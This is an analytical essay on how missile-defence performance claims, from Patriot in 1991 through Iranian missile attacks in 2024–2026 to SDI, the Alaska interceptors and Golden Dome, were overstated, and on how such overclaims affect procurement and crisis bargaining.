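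The official rate fell repeatedly over the next 14 months. The table combines Bush's speech with four later accounts: the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*; *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor; the GAO's September 1992 report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*; and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that began as a study for the American Physical Society.

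| Date | Who gave the figure | Share of engaged Scuds | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 98% | Interception |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% | Interception |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% | Overall success |
| February 1992 | Patriot project manager | About 70% | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% | Overall success |
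| April 1992 | Army | 52% | Warhead destroyed |
| April 1992 | Army, "high confidence" cases only | 25% | Warhead destroyed or disabled |
| September 1992 | GAO, cases with strong evidence | 9% | Warhead destroyed or disabled |

The early figures depended heavily on what crews saw. Patriot exploded near its target rather than hitting it, so a flash showed only that the interceptor had gone off. The system's computer recorded a "probable kill" when a Patriot detonated close to the Scud's predicted position. According to the House committee, the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the Patriot was likely to destroy the warhead. The Scuds also broke up as they fell, and crews fired at least 45% of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

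Better records might have corrected these impressions, but American crews did not routinely connect data recorders, apparently because they feared causing malfunctions. The project manager relied instead on two documents, and Davis found that they could not support the 70% figure. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Its compiler said he had never meant it to be an analysis of performance. The other was a draft study of damage on the ground, which covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage, although some units had not looked. One engineer had inspected the sites, days or weeks after the impacts.

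The Army withdrew that assessment and produced the April 1992 figures. GAO then examined the cases in which the Army had high confidence, about 11 of some 44 engagements. In about four it found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. In the other seven the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is therefore the share of engagements with strong evidence, and the true success rate could be higher. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well Patriot had performed.

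Even the published summary of GAO's report confuses the denominator, giving the 9% first as a share of Patriot launches and later as a share of engagements. Nine per cent of 158 launches would be 14 successes, while 9% of engagements would be four.

According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Army replied that Patriot had given "a miracle performance" but that the Army lacked scientific proof because it had collected its data in a war and not on a test range. Wartime conditions excuse poor data, but they do not justify announcing a figure of 96%. The committee thought Bush and the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had probably not known the claims were false.

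### The television videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and George Lewis looked for evidence beyond what the Army had used. News crews in Riyadh, Dhahran and Tel Aviv had filmed many of the engagements, often from their hotels. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) analysed 33 attempts by individual Patriots to stop a Scud.

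Their method uses the fireball from the exploding Patriot as a fixed point, since air friction stops the hot gas almost at once. A Scud at that height moved about 70 metres between one video frame and the next. Lewis and Postol measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud in the first frame that showed both, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved per frame. Call the result *N*. The Patriot might have exploded up to one frame earlier, when the Scud was closer, so

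miss distance ≥ (*N* − 1) × 70 metres

Filming at an angle makes both distances look shorter by the same factor, so *N* doesn't change if the explosion was on the Scud's path. If the explosion was far off the path, the Patriot missed anyway. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only when *N* was about three or more, a distance of at least 140 metres. A Patriot had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of a warhead to be likely to destroy it.

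They counted 25 clear misses. In the other eight attempts the fireball covered the Scud, but the videos then showed the warhead continuing to fall, an explosion on the ground, or both. They found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected the videos as a basis for counting hits or misses. The experts GAO consulted objected that 30 frames a second was too slow, that one camera could not establish a miss distance, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did not analyse the videos itself. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method and found most of the technical objections unconvincing, because a large enough gap shows a miss even if its exact size can't be measured.

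The Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis and the physicist Peter Zimmerman made a better objection in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). By then Postol and Lewis had counted 29 Scuds as failures for Patriot, including some whose attempted interception was not on video. The three critics argued that hardly any real success could have passed Postol and Lewis's tests. They accepted eight of the failures, where the Scud had caused extensive damage. Only four others were based mainly on clear misses, and most of the remaining 17 were based on a flash on the ground or a point of light emerging from the fireball. A disabled Scud can still fall fast and produce a flash when it lands. By the review's own figures, the impact of an intact missile releases about twice as much energy as its warhead's explosives.

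Stein and colleagues also reported two cases in which the videos seemed to show clear misses, but searchers had recovered Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments or with Patriot parts. The reviewers could not check this because the Army's scores for individual engagements were still classified at the time.

The objection weakens the claim that Patriot destroyed nothing, but it does not make the wartime figures credible. With eight failures in about 44 engagements, the success rate could have been at most 82%. Israel, which searched impact sites quickly, came to a much lower figure. Its wartime defence minister, Moshe Arens, and its military chief, Dan Shomron, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence points to a low success rate, but nobody can determine the exact rate without the missing recordings.

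### Hits, kills and denominators

A Patriot could hit a Scud without destroying its warhead, so the hit rate will usually be higher than the rate of destroyed warheads. The choice of denominator affects the result even more. The Army's 52% amounts to about 24 warheads if there were 46 engagements, as Lewis and Postol assumed. The table shows those 24, and the four kills with strong evidence, as percentages of different totals.

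| Denominator | Army's claimed 24 kills | Four kills with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 46 Scuds engaged | 52% | 9% |
| About 80 Scuds that landed in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia | 30% | 5% |
| 158 Patriots fired | 15% | 3% |

Someone deciding how many interceptors to buy needs to know the success rate per Patriot fired. The deputy project manager told GAO that this number was irrelevant to effectiveness, since crews normally fired two at each target. GAO disagreed, because it matters whether stopping a Scud takes one Patriot or a dozen.

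The rate per Scud engaged measures how often the defence succeeds once it fires. It leaves out both missiles that crews sensibly allowed to fall in the desert and missiles they should have stopped. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error had built up in the Patriot battery's computer, so the radar searched the wrong place and the crew never fired. By the Army's definition that Scud was not engaged, so it does not lower the success rate.

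### Iranian missile attacks, 2024 to 2026

After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, an Israeli military spokesman said that the defences had stopped 99% of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimated the rate for ballistic missiles alone. Iran had tried to fire 110 to 130 of them, and American officials said about half had failed on their own. That left 50 to 70 heading for Israel, of which nine or ten hit the ground:

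1 − 10/50 = 80%, and 1 − 9/70 = 87%

The figure rises to 97% when the count includes the missiles that failed by themselves and about 220 slow drones, nearly all shot down by aircraft. Fetter and Wright's lower figure is more useful for judging missile defence, though they assume that the defenders tried to stop every missile that came near.

In October 2024 Iran attacked Israel with only ballistic missiles. American and Iranian officials counted about 200, and Israeli officials about 180. In Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, the analyst Sam Lair suggests that 20 failed soon after launch, before Israeli radars could detect them. In Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, Lair used a Jordanian photographer's video and reports of impacts to estimate that 165 reached the last stage of flight and about 45 hit the ground. By these figures,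 about 78% of the missiles launched did not hit the ground, compared with 75% of those Israel detected and 73% of those that reached the last stage.

Most of the impacts were at Nevatim, an air base in the south. Israeli and American officials played the attack down, but researchers found more than 30 impact points there in commercial satellite images, according to OPB's *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (2024). Lair estimates the defence's success rate at 65% around Nevatim and 80% around Tel Aviv. The Israelis may have saved interceptors for the cities because ordinary warheads do little lasting damage to an air base, or the number of missiles may have overwhelmed the defence. If the first explanation is right, the Israelis chose to allow many of the impacts, but the public evidence cannot rule out either explanation.

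After the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel's defence ministry said it had intercepted 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles, the first precise figure Israel had given, according to Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. The Daily Telegraph similarly estimated that 16% got through, according to TRT World's *Iranian missiles directly hit 5 Israeli military bases in 12-day war* (2025). The same coverage described satellite radar data from Oregon State University researchers indicating that six missiles had hit five bases, in strikes Israel had not disclosed. The researchers cautioned that full confirmation would require site visits or high-resolution images, Iran International reported.

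The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 22 March an Israeli military spokesman said that the defences had intercepted about 92% of more than 400 missiles (Arab News, *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted*, 2026). The share of missiles that hit populated areas rose from 3% in the first two weeks to roughly 27% from 13 to 22 March, according to a count by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, cited in The Jerusalem Post. If Iran fired about 300 missiles in the first period and 100 in the second, the hits come to 9 + 27 = 36, or 9% of 400, which roughly fits the military's figure. Even if the 92% was correct, it would have misled an Israeli deciding in late March whether to go to a shelter.

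Cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, caused most of the increase. JINSA (2026) reported that they spread damage even when an interceptor hit the missile, so an interception no longer meant preventing harm. Israel was also reportedly letting some of these missiles through to save interceptors. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) reported that by 27 March the military had acknowledged nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases involving cluster warheads. It also quoted an analyst who called the Israeli data "fragmentary".

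Governments in the Gulf each used different terms. Reuters (2026) collected their counts on 3 March, four days into the war.

| Country | Missiles, as its ministry reported them | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 186 detected, 172 intercepted, 13 fell in the sea, 1 hit land | 92%, or 99% without those that fell in the sea |
| Qatar | 101 detected, 98 intercepted | 97% |
| Bahrain | 73 destroyed | None, because there is no denominator |
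| Kuwait | 178 monitored and intercepted | 100%, if the list is complete |

An interception rate should leave out missiles that fell in the sea only if the Emirates tracked them and chose not to fire. By 10 March the Emirates had reported detecting 262 missiles, of which 19 fell in the sea and two on land. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, put the implied rate at 95%, but the numbers give 92% with the sea impacts included and 99% without them. After that day the ministry reported missiles "engaged" instead of "detected" and stopped listing interceptions and impacts, so nobody could calculate a rate.

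*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, considers the Emirati and Kuwaiti rates plausible because Ukraine achieves similar ones when it has enough interceptors. It adds that the United States had not independently verified them. No public count for the Gulf is comparable to Fetter and Wright's work on 2024. To check the rates, an outsider would need to know how many missiles each country tried to stop, where the rest came down and how many interceptors it fired. Successful interceptions can also hurt people. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, lists at least eight people injured by falling debris in Qatar on the first day.

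The attackers' claims can at least be checked against the defenders' counts. Two weeks into the war the White House announced that Iran's "entire ballistic missile capacity" was "functionally destroyed", according to Jewish Insider (2026). Launches had fallen from more than 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week, which would have supported "greatly reduced". But the Emirates reported ten more missiles on 17 March, and their daily count had shown no clear decline since the third day of the war. Weeks later the Israeli military estimated that Iran still had 1,000 missiles able to reach Israel.

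### The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex near Isfahan. Within hours President Donald Trump said on television that Iran's key enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". This was an overclaim even if the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, had been destroyed, because Fordow's were deep inside a mountain and nobody had yet been able to look. The next morning General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said more carefully that all three sites had suffered extremely severe damage, but that a final assessment would take time.

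Two days later CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had estimated in an early assessment that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The White House said the assessment was wrong, and the agency described it as preliminary and low-confidence. On 25 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, cited new intelligence that the strikes had destroyed several key facilities, which Iran would need years to rebuild. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years, probably closer to two. The administration's National Security Strategy, published that December, said that the operation had "significantly degraded" the programme, which was milder language than Trump had used.

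These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Rebuilding a large underground plant could take years, while a small hidden plant with surviving centrifuges might start within months. In late June, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, called the damage severe but not total and said Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again in a matter of months. The word "obliterated" does not distinguish between buildings, centrifuges, uranium and the time Iran would need to make a bomb.

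The inspectors could establish some facts from a distance. Satellite images showed craters above Fordow, and monitoring found no rise in radiation outside the sites. Grossi expected very significant damage to the centrifuges there, but he was inferring this from their sensitivity to vibration. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 they had not entered the three bombed sites.

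The largest gap concerns uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when Israel's attacks began on 13 June 2025. With a little further enrichment to weapons grade, that would be enough for about ten bombs. By that November the agency could not verify how much of it survived or where it was. Satellite images can show a collapsed tunnel entrance, but not whether containers are behind it or whether somebody moved them beforehand. To settle the question, inspectors would need access to the sites, measurements of the material and records of any movements. They would also have to separate the damage of June 2025 from anything that happened in the 2026 war.

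## How overclaims affect what is bought and fielded

A widely repeated overclaim about a weapon can have no effect on a purchase if the buyers never heard it, did not believe it or had already made up their minds. To show that it changed a purchase, an investigator must first establish that the people deciding heard it before they decided. The investigator must then show that an accurate figure would have led them to choose differently, because the claimed performance met their threshold and the performance supported by evidence did not. Finally, the investigator must consider what else could explain the choice. This is usually the hardest step, because large weapons have many sponsors who support them for different reasons.

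In 1983 the US Army planned to rig the first two of four interceptor tests to deceive the Soviet Union. Some in Congress later worried that false results had helped to justify spending $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's programme to defend the country against Soviet missiles. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the plan had not affected the outcome of either test. It also found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress in reporting the fourth test, in 1984, as a success. The auditors therefore found no false claim that could have influenced Congress's spending. Reagan had announced the programme in March 1983, so a success in 1984 could have helped to sustain its funding but could not have prompted the programme.

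### Misdescribed tests in the early 1990s

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) covered seven flight tests of experimental interceptors between January 1990 and March 1992. The organisation running the programme had called five of the tests successes, but the auditors found that officials had inaccurately described some results of four of those five.

| Interceptor | What officials could accurately claim | What they overstated |
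|---|---|---|
| KITE, first test | The cooling of the sensor's window worked | That the shroud protecting the window had also proved effective |
| ERIS, first test | The test met the goals in its plan | That the interceptor had told the target apart from other objects |
| LEAP | The test achieved its set-up goals | Details of altitude and the target's position |
| Brilliant Pebbles, after a failed first test | Some of its reduced goals | That it was a "90-percent" success, that the tests had become increasingly sophisticated and that the first phase of testing was complete |

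The managers of Brilliant Pebbles, a design for interceptors in orbit, lowered the goals of the test before they scored it at 90%. They never tested the software for tracking a target or ran the more difficult daytime tests. Lowering the goals shrinks the denominator, much as discarding failed launches does. For example, a hypothetical flight that meets nine of 20 goals scores 45%, but it scores 90% if the managers first remove ten of the goals it will miss.

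Despite these claims, Brilliant Pebbles was never fielded. The Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993, after the Soviet collapse had removed much of the reason for it. The overclaims may have protected its development budget for a year or two, but showing that would require knowing what officials told the congressional committees and how close the committees came to cutting it.

### The decisions of 2000 and 2002

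Two presidents had to decide, a little over two years apart, whether to put long-range interceptors in Alaska. The Clinton administration planned to install 20 there first and to have 100 two years later, by the end of fiscal 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense*. President Bill Clinton put the decision off on 1 September 2000, saying in a speech at Georgetown University that the available information did not give enough confidence in the technology or in the operational effectiveness of the whole system. The interceptor had hit its target in one of three tests.

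In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the country would begin fielding interceptors in 2004. The directive behind the decision, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited the "changed security environment and progress made to date in our development efforts". The prototypes had by then hit in five of eight tests, although they missed in the latest, six days before the announcement. By the method used earlier for the 100% claim, five hits in eight support a success rate above 29%, compared with above 2% for the earlier one hit in three. The improved evidence was still far below what officials were telling Congress.

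Congress certainly heard an overclaim before the decision. General Kadish gave the 88% endgame figure in testimony in 2002, as Union of Concerned Scientists researchers noted that year. The claim of effectiveness "in the 90% range" came in March 2003, after the decision, so it could have influenced only later funding votes. The public record does not show which figures reached Bush.

Whether 88% instead of 54%, the rate for whole attempts in Kadish's own list, would have changed anyone's choice depends on how likely that person thought an attack was. Suppose that the system costs $40 billion, which is roughly what the United States had spent on it by 2016, and that it would face one attack doing $2 trillion in damage. The damage figure is invented. The lowest probability of attack at which the system is worth its cost is then

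- at 54%: 40 / (0.54 × 2,000) = 3.7%
- at 88%: 40 / (0.88 × 2,000) = 2.3%

The overclaim changes the decision only for a buyer who puts the probability of an attack between 2.3% and 3.7%. A buyer who puts it at 5% would buy the interceptor at either success rate, and one who puts it at 1% would not buy it in either case. Different damage figures would shift this range, but a buyer who is frightened enough of an attack will always accept a poor interceptor.

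The Union of Concerned Scientists, severe critics of the system, write that the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it hard for Congress to question the president on defence. Bush gave the missile programmes of North Korea and other "rogue states" as the reason for hurrying. American officials had said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme.

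Other causes predated Kadish's slide. A 1999 law made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as technologically possible, and Bush promised one in the 2000 election campaign. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories, was an obstacle until the United States left it in June 2002.

There was also a respectable argument for fielding a system early. A few unreliable interceptors might stop a missile that would otherwise certainly arrive, and the armed forces would learn to run the system while engineers improved it. This argument doesn't depend on the 88% figure, or even the 54% one.

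On this evidence, the success rates probably did not decide the matter. Officials' general confidence in the technology had more influence, since the directive gave progress as a reason. The percentages may have made that confidence harder for sceptics in Congress to challenge. Clinton's deferral shows that a president could state doubts about a weapon and delay it, but those doubts may not have been decisive either. He also cited the need to consult allies and Russia, and he had less than five months left in office.

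### Installing interceptors before testing them

The decision to field came with an exemption from the Pentagon's normal rules for buying complex weapons. Under those rules, officials compare ways of meeting a military need, set performance requirements and specify the tests a weapon must pass before it counts as operational. The Missile Defense Agency could instead set its own requirements and review its own performance. It could also proceed without estimating the total cost. It paid for most of its work, including the interceptors in silos, from research funds, which receive less scrutiny than procurement funds.

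A required success rate is a decision threshold written down in advance. Without one, the agency could report progress after almost any test, and Congress had no agreed figure to check an overclaim against.

The agency began installing each of the first two versions of the kill vehicle before it had attempted an intercept. The first version went into silos two or three years before it destroyed a target, depending on whether one counts the 2006 test, and the second went in more than five years before. The vibration fault of December 2010 could therefore have affected the ten copies of the second version already in place. If the agency had tested that version before installing it, it would have had only a prototype to correct.

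By 2016 the programme had cost $40 billion. Not all of that spending was due to haste, but the Union of Concerned Scientists found that identifying and fixing the causes of failed tests had taken considerable time and money. In 2012, a National Academy of Sciences study had recommended completely overhauling the interceptors, the sensors and how crews would use them.

Supporters of early fielding can point out that the threat did arrive. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017, and by then the United States had interceptors in silos. But the 11 years between the two tests were long enough to prove a design before buying dozens of interceptors.

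### Golden Dome's promises and its price

Golden Dome is President Donald Trump's plan for a far larger shield, with interceptors in orbit as well as on land and at sea. A January 2025 executive order called for a design to defend against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). That May, Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the success rate would be very close to 100%. He also expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which is in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Nobody had yet tested the orbiting interceptors the plan depended on, so no evidence could have supported a success rate.

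The Pentagon has since changed the completion date and the price. In March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put them at 2035 and $185 billion. Two months later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices proposals for Congress, estimated that a shield broadly consistent with Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) explains that its analysts devised a "notional" design because the Pentagon had not released its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* lists the notional design's four layers of interceptors.

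| Layer | Size | Intended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 7,800 satellites | Up to ten ICBMs launched almost together, and hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at high speed |
| Upper surface layer | Three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each | ICBMs |
| Lower surface layer | Four sites with 48 naval-type interceptors each | ICBMs and hypersonic gliders |
| Regional | 35 sites with shorter-range interceptors | ICBMs, hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles |

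The space layer costs $743 billion, about 60% of the total. An interceptor has to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, so it must already be close by in a low orbit. There the thin upper atmosphere drags satellites down, and CBO assumes that each lasts five years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* explains. Twenty years of cover therefore takes four full sets:

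4 × 7,800 × $22 million = $686 billion

Most of the rest is development and operation. The number of satellites is uncertain. The American Physical Society panel estimated about 16,000 for ten missiles, roughly twice as many.

Guetlein responded to CBO, "They're not estimating what we're building". He argued that CBO had taken old equipment designed to defend small areas and multiplied it to cover a continent. According to MeriTalk's *Sen King*, David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, agreed at a Senate hearing on 29 September that CBO had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's system "at all". He said the real cost could be higher or lower.

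The Pentagon's figure also covers ten years, while CBO's covers 20. Guetlein has said that the Pentagon won't buy interceptors in orbit if they prove unaffordable. Without that layer, CBO's design would cost about $450 billion, still more than twice the Pentagon's figure. The shorter period may explain some of the remaining gap, and cheaper technology might explain more. If they don't explain all of it, the Pentagon must be planning a smaller shield than the one CBO inferred from the order. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Republican who supports the project, told a conference that it would be "a multitrillion-dollar project" if built to the president's vision, TribLive reported.

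Guetlein says the design is secret because of the threat from foreign intelligence. That is a reason to keep it out of the newspapers, but not to keep it from congressional analysts whom the Pentagon could brief in private. Guetlein complained that CBO had not consulted his office before publishing, but Mosher said in August that the office had repeatedly refused CBO's requests for a briefing (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief*, 2026). The first briefing took place five days before the September hearing (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

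Even the $1.2 trillion design would not do what Trump described. CBO judged that it could "fully engage" an attack by a country such as North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it. Breaking Defense reported that CBO also said engaging an attack is not the same as defeating it, because no defence works perfectly every time.

### What Congress has paid for

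In July 2025, two months after Trump announced Golden Dome, Congress approved about $24 billion for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. Lawmakers had all had the chance to hear Trump's claims, and CBO would not publish its estimate of the full system for another ten months. This is the best argument that Golden Dome's overclaims affected a purchase, but it is incomplete. The money was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and Republicans had other reasons to vote for their president's programme. No lawmaker is on record as having needed a success rate near 100% to vote yes.

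The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee recently proposed less money for Golden Dome than the administration requested. Its stated reason was how the programme should be funded, so the lower figure is not a verdict on the technology, although doubts about feasibility may have influenced some senators. For the 2027 fiscal year the administration asked for about $17.5 billion, with only $400 million in the regular budget and the rest in another reconciliation bill. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported the committee's view that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. To make the funding more dependable, the committee's November 2026 draft provided $9.4 billion, over 20 times the regular request, based on figures in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The draft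 is not law, and temporary funding for the government runs out on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

The latest test results need similar care. On 11 August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones in a competition to develop the orbiting interceptors. These were ground tests of components, such as propulsion and the transfer of data from sensors to interceptors, and not every company had to demonstrate the same things. On 1 December Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write software for the armed satellites because of weak results at that first stage. Two more had reportedly lost their places in work on launching an interceptor from a spacecraft. UA.News' *SpaceX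 drops out of US Golden Dome software competition* reports that SpaceX remains in the hardware part of the competition.

Both accounts can be true if the companies met a minimum standard and the Pentagon then kept only the best. In that case "12 passed" was accurate, but Congress could learn little from it about how well the components worked. Flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the next milestone, a company must launch an interceptor to a designated point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile as it accelerates.

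### The case for a limited defence

In September 2026 Guetlein described a narrower aim. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect and improve equipment it already has, to deter a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders) or an attack by a "rogue nation". Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, and other new technology would follow by 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* notes that the 2028 stage is much smaller than the job Trump's order set.

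Supporters have a reasonable argument for starting there. An attacker who wants to coerce the United States with one or two missiles, or to kill a handful of leaders, has to be confident that the missiles will arrive. If a defence has a 70% chance of stopping a warhead, an attacker who fires one has a 30% chance of getting it through, which may be too low to risk American retaliation. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon policy official, told the September hearing that the shield should be expansive but could come in stages. Thomas Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed to an existing military list of assets to defend as one way to decide what to protect first.

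Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study, doubt that even this will work. In October 2026 they argued in War on the Rocks that a limited attack could still be large. By their figures, one missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and a coercive strike by Russia or China could consist of a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. At four interceptors per warhead, the accidental launch could use up almost all of the 44 interceptors now in silos, and the coercive strike would take 240, not counting decoys. The planned interceptor with several kill vehicles would reduce the number needed, but it is due two years after the first stage.

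Lamb and Grego also reject the likely additions. The naval interceptor in CBO's lower layer destroyed an ICBM-class target in 2020, but in a scripted test against a simple target. They expect that preparing it for this role would take a decade or more. They think useful directed-energy weapons are decades away, if possible at all. They want the United States to cancel the orbiting interceptors, partly because of how other countries may respond, and to put its effort into arms control.

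They accept that the current system has some capability against a very limited attack. Their objection is strongest against anyone who promises reliable protection, and weaker against a supporter who only wants to make a small attack less tempting. Such a supporter still has to say how much that deterrence is worth and who will get it. At the hearing, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage seemed to be "not in the cards", and asked "who is protected and who isn't?" The programme's office declined to comment.

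## How overclaims affect negotiations and crises

A government buying a weapon is better off knowing how well it works. In a negotiation or a crisis, the government also cares what its opponent believes, and it may gain by exaggerating how well the weapon works.

War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to find one. In one example, two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do each of them harm worth 20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, and any split that gives both sides more than 30 is better for both than fighting. But if each is certain it will win, both value war at 80, and no split of 100 can give 80 to both.

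Overconfidence on one side alone can prevent a settlement. With these costs, no split satisfies both states if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. Suppose one state correctly puts its chance at 0.5, while officials in the other have persuaded their leaders that a new weapon raises their chance to 0.95. The estimates add up to 1.45, so bargaining fails.

The two states could avoid this by comparing what they know, but each has private information about its strength and a reason to misstate it. If claiming to be strong made an opponent demand less, weak states would make the claim as readily as strong ones, so a sensible opponent would learn nothing from it. A signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks serious enough that a weaker state might not send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and making public commitments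 that would be politically damaging to break. Some of these signals themselves raise the risk of war.

States also have reasons to hide their strength. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise and lost the war.

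*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Finding an overclaim in the months before a war therefore does not by itself show that the overclaim caused the war.

### When a government hears its own bluff

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that knows its own strength. In a real government, the president or prime minister learns about a weapon from officials, and may hear the same exaggerated figure that the enemy hears.

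Suppose a government faces a demand, and conceding would mean a loss of 20. If it refuses, there is a 0.5 probability of the attack in the earlier shield example, which does 100 in damage if the defence fails. At 97% interception, the expected loss from refusing is 1.5, so refusing is clearly better. At 50%, it is 25, so conceding is better. Refusing is the better choice only if the interception rate is above 60%. A leader who believes the 97% figure when the true rate is 50% would therefore refuse, thinking the chance of disaster is 1.5% when it is 25%.

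The same overclaim might also deter the opponent. Suppose the opponent attacks with probability 0.3 if it believes the claim and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the true interception rate is 50%.

| Who believes the 97% claim | What the government does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Concedes | 20 |
| Only the opponent, and the government knows this | Refuses | 15 |
| Only the government's own leaders | Refuses | 25 |
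| Both | Refuses | 15 |

A bluff that deceives both sides does no harm in this example, but it would if the demand were smaller. If conceding meant losing 10, well-informed leaders would concede, because they would lose 15 on average by refusing. Leaders who believed the 97% figure would refuse, because they would expect to lose only 0.3 × 0.03 × 100 = 0.9.

Fearon's reasoning suggests that the worst case in the table is also a likely one. An opponent has good reason to discount what a government says about its own weapons, but the government's leaders have less reason to doubt their own officials.

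### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were working on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce X-ray beams for destroying missiles. The physicist Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, wrote directly to senior officials about it. Roy Woodruff, who was responsible for the programme, thought the letters "overly optimistic and technically incorrect" and drafted corrections. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compares Teller's letters with Woodruff's corrections.

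| Teller's letter | Woodruff's draft correction |
|---|---|
| To George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, December 1983: results of a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was qualitative, meaning less close, and many questions of physics remained |
| To Keyworth: the laser was ready for engineering | It was not, because the laboratory still needed experiments to judge whether a weapon was feasible |
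| To Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, December 1984: the laser, known as Excalibur, would reach its intended brightness in the foreseeable future | At current funding it would not do so that century; with about $150 million a year it might |
| To Nitze: one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" |

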